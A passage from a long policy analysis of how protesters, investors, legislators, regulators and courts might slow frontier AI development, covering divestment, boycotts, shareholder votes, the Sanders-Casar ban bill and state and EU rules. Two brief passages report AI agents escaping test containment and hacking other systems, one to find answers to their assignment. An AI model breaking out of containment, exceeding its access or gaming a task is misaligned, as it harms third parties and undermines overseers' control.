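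The dispute also shows that government purchasing can work against campaigners. Many opponents of military AI would support Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon used its contracts to try to remove those limits. Campaigners could ask Congress for a rider barring defense money for those uses. This would bind the military whichever company supplied its models, but it would not stop companies from training new ones.

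### OpenAI and the federal backstop

A federal guarantee for AI companies' debts would create a much larger target. At a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could help the company pay for chips by providing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders accept a lower interest rate.

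Friar withdrew the remark within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, but he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories.

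OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help. In an October 27 letter to the White House, it proposed extending the chip factory tax credit to AI data centers and the companies that make their servers. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the credit, but the credit could then continue without a yearly vote.

Under a 1990 budget law, Congress generally has to appropriate money for the expected cost of a new loan guarantee before an agency can issue it. If the government wanted to guarantee $100 billion of data center debt and expected to lose 5 percent, it would need a $5 billion appropriation. Opponents could block the entire $100 billion guarantee by defeating that appropriation.

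Congress would find a rescue harder to refuse during a financial crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue for banks, 228–205. Stock prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version, 263–171. Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts this kind of reversal when the result of rejecting a proposal gets worse.

Even if Congress refuses to fund a rescue, the executive may be able to use other money. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a rescue of American carmakers. Eight days later President George W. Bush announced that he would lend the industry $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund. To prevent a similar rescue of AI companies, opponents would need a rider that also covered money Congress had already provided, as the Cambodia rider did in 1973.

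## Can protesters raise the cost of private capital for AI?

Protesters can try to put pressure on a privately financed AI company by persuading customers to stop paying, investors to sell their shares or vote against management, lenders to charge more interest, and insurers to raise premiums or refuse cover. Some of this pressure reduces revenue. The rest raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors and lenders require before they will fund it. A company that expects a data center to return 10 percent a year will build it if investors require 9 percent but not if they require 11.

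Earlier campaigns suggest that selling shares does very little. Pressure on a few large business customers has sometimes done much more.

### When do companies give in?

*The Calculus of Compromise* (Luders, 2012) explains how local civil rights campaigns won concessions in the South. Luders compares what a protest costs its target with what the target would lose by conceding. A business is most likely to give in when the protest costs it a lot and conceding would cost it little. Luders also counts the costs to third parties, such as neighboring businesses, which may press the target to settle.

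The Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, fits this account. In 1960 Black students sat at its whites-only lunch counter day after day, and regular customers stayed away. The manager put the cost at about $200,000, and the year's profits fell by half. The store could end the protest and keep its business intact by serving everyone.

AI companies can also make cheap concessions, such as changing one contract. Google gave up little revenue in 2018 when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video, after more than 3,000 employees objected. But stopping the development of new models would cost a company like OpenAI or Anthropic most of its future business, so it would concede only if a protest did it enormous damage.

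### What protest does to share prices

Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all of which The New York Times had covered. They compared each company's share price with the price predicted from its past movements and the wider market. From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, shares returned on average about 1 percentage point less than expected. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other major company news, the shortfall was 0.4 points.

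Some of that drop may have had other causes. Most of the period came before the protest, and King and Soule found that protesters tended to choose large companies that were already performing poorly.

Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points. Protests over labor or consumer issues also did more damage than others. But BYU News reported that neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott had a clear effect. Companies that had received heavy coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew a lot about them. This is discouraging for opponents of AI, since the leading developers are in the news every day.

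Also, a fall in the share price costs a company money only if it is selling new shares or paying with them. If Anthropic's price had been 1 percent lower at its November 2026 offering, it would have raised about $810 million less than the $81 billion it did raise, but the same fall a month later would not have reduced its cash.

### Selling shares in South Africa's trading partners

In the 1980s, anti-apartheid campaigners asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. About 150 educational institutions had done so by the end of the decade, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*.

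Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether the boycott of South Africa affected share prices. One test covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, as TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008) describes. They found little discernible effect on the American companies involved or on South Africa's own financial markets. One reason was that South Africa accounted for very little of these companies' business. They also suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares from socially responsible investors to "more indifferent" ones.

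The first reason doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, because AI is their whole business, but the second does, because other buyers would again take the divested shares. The study measured only financial effects. Divestment may have hurt apartheid in other ways, for example by keeping it in the news and helping to persuade Congress to impose sanctions in 1986.

### How much would divestment cost an AI company?

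Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derived a formula for the effect of divestment on the cost of capital. When some investors refuse to hold certain shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to hold more of them. The lower price gives the new owners a higher expected return, which is also what the company must offer when it raises money. The extra return is approximately:

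P × V × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²) × s²

P is the extra return that investors normally expect from shares over safe assets, and V is the targeted companies' share of the market. The fraction g is the share of all invested wealth whose owners refuse to hold those companies, so g/(1 − g) is the refusers' wealth divided by everyone else's. The correlation r measures how closely the targeted shares move with the rest of the market. If the two move almost together, other investors see them as near substitutes and need only a small discount to buy more of the targeted shares. The ratio s is the volatility of the targeted shares divided by that of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen treat s as 1 in their short version.

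Their main example uses American companies that an index of socially responsible shares leaves out. They set P at 6 percent, V at 27 percent, g at 2 percent and r at 0.93, which gives an effect of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Even if the share of wealth refusing to hold these companies were a third, the highest estimate they found, the effect would be about 0.1 percentage points.

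AI shares could be more sensitive because they are more volatile. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that shares in frontier AI companies make up 20 percent of the market, have a correlation of 0.8 with other shares and are one and a half times as volatile as the market. The last column applies the result to $81 billion, the size of Anthropic's offering.

| Share of wealth that refuses AI companies | Rise in cost of capital | Extra return investors would expect each year on $81 billion |
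|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.02 percentage points | $16 million |
| 20 percent | 0.24 percentage points | $197 million |
| 50 percent | 0.97 percentage points | $787 million |

At 2 percent, no developer would change its plans. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) think that socially responsible investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect on the companies they studied. With the AI figures, half the market would have a similar effect, although the formula is approximate and may be less reliable for such large changes. That is still far more than any protest movement could organize.

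The formula also shows why it would be hard to raise one developer's cost of capital. If the target made up 2 percent of the market instead of 20 and the other figures stayed the same, the effect would be a tenth as large, because the remaining investors would have far fewer shares to absorb. A single company's shares are usually more volatile than a group's, which would offset part of the difference.

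Berk and van Binsbergen checked their theory against two decades of changes to the socially responsible index. When a company joined, its share price rose by about a quarter of 1 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. But Luo and Balvers (2015), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, conclude that shares some institutions shun, such as those of "sin" industries, pay a substantial "boycott risk premium", and that the effect spreads to companies nobody has targeted. If they are right, the table's figures are too low. However, many funds have avoided "sin" industries for decades, whereas most large funds hold AI companies and have profited from them.

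If a campaign succeeds, a developer short of money might cut safety research before product development, since safety research brings in less revenue.

### Supermarkets and genetically modified food

European campaigners had much more success in the late 1990s against genetically modified (GM) food. They had little leverage over Monsanto, the American company that sold many of the seeds, so groups such as Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998. Other major European supermarkets and food manufacturers had done the same by spring 1999.

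Supermarkets had a lot to lose if shoppers stopped trusting their food, and they could concede with little loss by replacing modified soya with ordinary soya in much the same products. Shoppers had seen almost no benefit from the modified kind, so few missed it. Once one chain could advertise that it was free of GM ingredients, competitors that did nothing also risked losing customers.

The campaign also came at a good time. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and many Europeans lost confidence in official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

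Governments had started to act before most supermarkets did. In 1997, several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999, five countries said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crops for several years. The supermarkets helped by showing politicians that consumers preferred ordinary food, but the approval rules also favored opponents. A company needed permission to sell a new crop in Europe, so a minority of governments could keep it off the market by refusing to agree. Frontier AI developers do not need such permission in the United States.

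The campaign nearly closed one large market but did not end the technology's use. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. American farmers kept planting it, and European farmers kept feeding their animals imported GM soya.

### Is there a supermarket for AI?

Anthropic's biggest customers are other companies, so campaigners could try to reach it the same way. The closest equivalents to supermarkets are probably the large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell access to several developers' models to thousands of businesses. But Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers, and Google builds its own models. If they stopped selling frontier AI, they would lose far more than the supermarket chain Iceland did when it changed its ingredients.

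Other business customers are harder to organize. A bank saves money by using AI to review contracts, and its own customers may not know or care. Many other businesses buy AI too, for many purposes. If one of them wants to leave OpenAI, the obvious substitute is another company's frontier model, which is like replacing one brand of genetically modified soya with another.

Customers in creative industries are more exposed to protest. Audiences and workers may object more to AI in a film than to AI in a bank's back office. After a 2023 strike, Hollywood studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. The agreement restricted how studios could use the technology but not what developers could build.

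Campaigners might get further by asking large customers to set conditions on the AI they buy than by asking them to give it up. Hospitals, universities and insurers could agree to buy only from developers that let outside experts test their models for safety. Buyers could then keep using the technology, and developers could comply and stay in business. If enough large buyers set the same conditions, every developer would have a reason to meet them. This could make development more careful, but would slow it only if the tests took time or developers had to wait for the results.

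### The ChatGPT boycott

Consumers have already tried a boycott. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the QuitGPT campaign to persuade people to stop using ChatGPT began in January 2026. It grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon just as the government was cutting off Anthropic.

On Saturday, February 28, the number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* by Lee (2026) of the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. One-star reviews rose 775 percent, and new downloads fell 13 percent. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, though Axios said in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

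Actual use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Part of this was probably the usual weekend drop, because the total was only 2 percent below the previous week's. Worldwide, daily use rose 3 percent on Monday. Lee also gives no starting number for removals, so we can't tell from the large percentage how many people left.

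QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that this figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the campaign. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users. If every one had also cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or at most about 3 percent of its annualized revenue, which was already above $20 billion at the end of 2025. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and when they leave, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions.

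The boycott may still have helped win a change to the contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal. He said it would amend the contract so that the Pentagon could not use its AI for surveillance of US citizens at home, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Employees and the press were also criticizing the deal, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. OpenAI changed one contract but kept building models, as Luders's comparison would predict.

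*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market had dropped below half. The boycott was probably not the main reason. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) had described the decline on February 5, more than three weeks before the Pentagon deal, and Google's Gemini accounted for much of it.

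*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a share listing. But by early November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI* (ClawBeat, 2026).

### Can shareholders vote for caution?

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially minded investors buy shares and vote instead of selling. A small investor can sometimes win this way. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, got three of its candidates elected to the company's board after large investment funds supported them. The fund had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for returns as well as for the climate. Exxon still expanded its oil production afterward.

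The same campaign would fail at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of the company but controls about 61 percent of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Even if every other shareholder at either company voted to pause the development of new models, the founders could defeat the proposal.

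A shareholder proposal can embarrass management even if it loses. An annual meeting gives campaigners a fixed date and a public count, as a funding vote in Congress does. But shareholders' voting power depends on how many shares they own, and most proposals are advisory. In 2024 a union federation's proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines won 37.5 percent of the vote, a high figure for such a proposal. A request to stop a profitable activity would probably do much worse, because big funds have a duty to protect their clients' returns.

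Anthropic limited its investors' power long before it listed its shares. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave them the power to choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

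Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to stop investors from pushing the company to put profit ahead of safety. It also makes it harder for protesters to influence the company by buying shares, because they would have to persuade the trustees or the directors chosen by the trustees. They may be easier to persuade than investment funds, since the trustees are supposed to consider the public interest. But the trustees and directors could decide that Anthropic serves the public best by staying at the frontier of AI.

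The listing opened one new route, a shareholder lawsuit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if they think directors of a public benefit corporation have failed to balance these interests. They need at least 2 percent of the shares in a private company, which at Anthropic would have cost billions of dollars, but only $2 million worth in a listed one. A suit would still be hard to win, because directors have strong legal protection as long as they make an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

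Under a federal rule adopted in 2020, a shareholder can put a proposal to a vote only after holding $25,000 of stock for at least a year, or a smaller amount for longer. An ordinary buyer who first bought in November 2026 could not qualify before late 2027.

### Slowing one company or all of them

When people quit ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini, they may slow OpenAI, but they give its competitors more money. An employee walkout or a shareholder revolt has the same weakness if it affects only one developer. This is a serious problem for campaigners who want to slow AI development as a whole, but less of one for those who want to change a particular company's behavior, because its competitors' gains add to the pressure on it.

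In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the leading developers had no serious plan for controlling the risks and that the government was too close to the industry to act. Marcus would end the boycott once the companies could make AI reliable. No competitor would benefit, because the boycott covers every developer. But it asks people to give up something useful, whereas QuitGPT only asked them to switch. Chatbot use was also growing. Six leading chatbots had 76 billion visits and app sessions in September, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

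Lenders could have a wider effect, because several developers depend on borrowed money for their data centers, often through the cloud companies that build them. Lenders can also act much faster than shareholders, as they did in South Africa. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Unlike the universities that sold shares, the banks were taking money out of the country, and that September the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. Protest abroad was only part of the reason the banks withdrew, because they were worried about unrest and a state of emergency as well as criticism at home.

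AI companies are less exposed to a sudden withdrawal of funding. Data-center bonds often run for many years, so lenders who refuse to lend more still can't demand early repayment. Google and Meta can also pay from profits, and in the autumn Anthropic had enough cash to cover the coming year's computing and infrastructure commitments. The most vulnerable companies are probably the smaller cloud providers that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. One of these, CoreWeave, had to offer 9.25 percent interest on $2 billion of bonds in May 2025, several percentage points more than the largest technology companies paid.

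Lenders charge CoreWeave more because they doubt it will always be able to pay, so protesters would have to add to those doubts to raise its borrowing costs. Insurers also respond to risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. The clauses reflect fear of lawsuits more than sympathy with protesters, but if they become common, businesses will bear more of the risk of using any developer's models.

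Investors' mood affects all these pressures. When they are eager to buy AI shares and bonds, companies can easily replace the few who refuse. If investors began to doubt that AI would be profitable, the same protest might confirm their fears, and companies that needed to borrow would all have trouble at the same time. Protesters can't choose when that happens. Falling demand and high interest rates caused much of the nuclear utilities' difficulty in raising money.

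Protesters may have more influence over delay. Suppose a data-center developer has borrowed $10 billion at 9 percent. If divestment raised its interest rate by 0.02 percentage points, the smallest effect in the table, it would pay an extra $2 million a year. If local opposition kept the finished building from opening for a year, it would owe $900 million in interest while earning nothing from the site.

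## What can public authorities do about AI without a budget to cut?

Campaigners who want to halt frontier AI mostly ask governments to forbid it, because governments aren't the ones paying for it. American states can already fine a developer for failing to report a safety incident, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe. But no American agency can simply refuse to let a company train a model. A court might be able to order a company to stop, and campaigners asked for such an order in November 2026.

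### A treaty, a national ban or a chip cutoff

PauseAI, a volunteer group founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* describes two possible routes, a treaty that a small group of countries would start and others would join, or a cutoff in the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of these three paused, the whole industry would have to. It asks its volunteers to lobby these companies and the governments that have power over them, and uses protests to win attention and recruits.

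The chip companies have little reason to agree. AI brings in most of Nvidia's revenue, so a pause would cost it far more than a protest could. Governments have a better chance of stopping supplies. The United States and the Netherlands already require export licenses for the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and have blocked some exports to China. But they do this to hold back a rival, not their own companies. Even after a cutoff, developers would still have the chips they already own.

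PauseAI is inconsistent about whether one country could pause alone. Its strategy page says competition makes an international pause necessary. But PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that banning cutting-edge models in the United States, or "even just in California", would be enough at first because other countries are far behind. That argument is weaker now that the best Chinese models are only some months behind American ones.

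National bans could also spread without a treaty. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, another campaign group, is working with legislators in several places to introduce bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks.

### Harrison's estimates of what protest achieved

PauseAI tells doubters that protest has worked against other technologies. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) tried to estimate how much difference such protests made. Harrison compared the chance of each outcome with and without the protests. If Germany had a 60 percent chance of giving up nuclear power with protests and a 40 percent chance without, the protests added 20 percentage points.

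| Outcome | Points added by protest | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard halts a test of reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | 30–60 | University advisers |
| British scientists cancel a similar test | 10–30 | The project team |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 | Government |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 | Government |
| Reagan moves toward the freeze campaign's position | 20–40 | President |
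| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 | Governments |
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 | Government |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 | Government |
| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s | 5–25 | Governments |
| Countries tighten the ozone treaty from 1990 | 1–10 | Governments |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30–50 | Governments |

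These figures are rough personal judgments. Harrison spent only two to four hours researching each case and had taken part in AI protests. The list also includes only cases where someone restrained a technology, so it can't show how often protest fails.

Harrison corrected the definition after publication. The first version subtracted the event's chance without protests from 100 percent, but Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, pointed out that an event wasn't certain beforehand just because it eventually happened. In the German example, the first version would have credited protest with 60 percentage points instead of 20.

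Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, argued that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important to national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like railroads than CFCs, and that copying the campaigns against nuclear power and modified crops could do harm. Harrison replied that those industries also had a lot to lose. A 2010 law extending the life of Germany's reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to their owners, and Germany still closed them. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which Harrison thought was probably more than AI companies were spending in 2023. AI companies have since increased their spending considerably, and one industry-backed political committee started with more than $100 million for the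 2026 elections.

Michael Dello said that governments restrained nuclear weapons, CFCs and modified crops after people had begun using them, but that it might be too late to restrain an AI more capable than people once it was in use. Harrison agreed that restraint would have to come first, and thought modified crops were perhaps the best comparison because they were profitable and no disaster had preceded the campaign against them.

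In the cases on Harrison's list that involved large companies, governments made the final decision. Protest and boycotts helped, but Germany's utilities, for example, didn't close their reactors voluntarily. This supports PauseAI's view that laws and treaties are better than relying on companies to restrain themselves. In 2023 Harrison thought a pause had too few powerful allies to succeed soon and expected AI protests mainly to raise awareness, but in 2026 a senator introduced a bill to impose a pause.

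### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and published its text with Representative Greg Casar of Texas later that month. In his announcement, he cited a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

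*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, deploying or funding such a system. Because investors and lenders could break the law by financing one, the ban would do far more to cut off private capital than divestment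 could.

The bill would temporarily pause other advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that much for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would include systems trained with far less computation than today's most advanced ones. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

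If campaigners got the bill passed, it would reverse the default outcome, and they could then use the yearly budget to prolong the pause. If the House refused to fund the department, officials could not fully staff it and the pause would continue, unless the final law let the pause expire on a fixed date.

Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which Senator Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

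An American law can't directly stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model in China. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use export controls and other tools to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would work with the State Department on those agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries signing.

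### The bill's chances

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. It faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he vetoed the bill, supporters would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him.

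Supporters of an AI ban could try to attach it to a bill the president wants. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, as part of a $95 billion foreign aid package that President Biden signed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year while he sought a buyer. Unlike a refusal to fund a missile, a ban on private activity therefore depends on officials being willing to enforce it.

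### Arguments over the ban

Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control of AI, the government should not let them make it more powerful. Casar said letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...". Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, said superintelligence could go very well or very badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

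Some people who share these worries still oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and says a pause of several years may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has urged the United States and China to make an enforceable deal.

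Competition with China is probably the strongest objection to acting alone. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and said the United States was ahead. A pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up, though tighter chip controls could slow them. People who think no one could control superintelligence would answer that building it first is not a victory. But if only American companies stop, the same danger might come later from another country.

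The bill also has drafting problems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of the banned traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the permanent ban would cover models already in use. That fits poorly with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI and with his enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs. Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects that the bill treats any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor, and that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

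Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. The day before he called for the ban in a social media post, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. A narrower bill would be easier to explain, but it would have to specify how much help from AI in AI research is too much. The broader bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

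### What states can require

State laws don't need approval from Congress or the president. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

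These laws impose duties and modest costs but don't let a state refuse permission to develop a model. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's disclosure law. Newsom has since become more willing to act, and in September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

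A state might also be able to ban sales of a dangerous model. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of those pigs were raised in other states. But a developer shut out of California could still train its model elsewhere and sell it in other states. Similarly, if a local government refuses to allow a data center, the developer can look for another site.

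Congress may limit what states can do. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) drafted a federal system for governing frontier AI in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would override state laws on the "development" of models for three years, but not state laws on their "deployment". Federal and state governments already divide authority over reactors in a similar way.

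### Europe's power over its own market

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in the European Union. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

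The Commission can therefore take a model off a large market, which no American state can do. But developers don't need its approval before selling a model there, so sales continue until the Commission intervenes. It also can't stop training in the United States. A developer could give up European sales, or sell an older model there while continuing its research.

On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, Europe's powers would be weakest during development, which is the stage that campaigners for a pause most want to stop.

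### Consumer protection cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive or unfairly harm consumers. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press, their claims include that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

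Such cases usually end with payments, warnings or changes to a product. The FTC has occasionally gone further, as in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But Everalbum could still have trained new models on data it had properly obtained. An order against OpenAI over children's safety would probably restrict who can use ChatGPT and how, without preventing the company from training its next model.

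### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

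California's Unfair Competition Law allows a court to stop an "unfair" practice even if no other law forbids it. A judge could therefore stop AI development without a vote in any legislature. Development now continues unless someone intervenes, but a preliminary injunction would require the companies to stop while the case continued.

Winning such an order would be very hard. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023 by ruling that they can count resources they spent responding to the practice they are challenging. But the nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge that building a model is unfair even though it has not yet caused the harm they fear. California courts sometimes decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies will probably argue that Congress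 should decide this one. They would also appeal any injunction immediately, and a higher court could suspend it.

If the court doesn't dismiss the lawsuit early on, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal documents about risks. But the companies can keep training and selling models unless a judge orders them to stop.

### Would a license help?

A licensing law would give opponents a decision to contest before a developer acts. The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest current proposal. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would instead require developers to submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing program. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill, which is still in committee, would end the program after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A broader bill from Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee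 Republican, includes an evaluation program with the same name, according to her office.

A daily fine is weaker than a license that officials can refuse. A minimum fine of $1 million a day would be about half of 1 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter pace, so a company might pay it if a release was valuable enough. A law meant to stop the release would also have to forbid it.

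The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have independent verification organizations check developers' safety, but companies could ignore their recommendations. An aide to Lori Trahan told Transformer that the version the sponsors planned to introduce would require companies to do whatever the verifier considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. A verifier could then presumably hold up a dangerous release. Whether it did would depend largely on who chose and paid it, because a developer free to choose would have reason to look for a lenient one.

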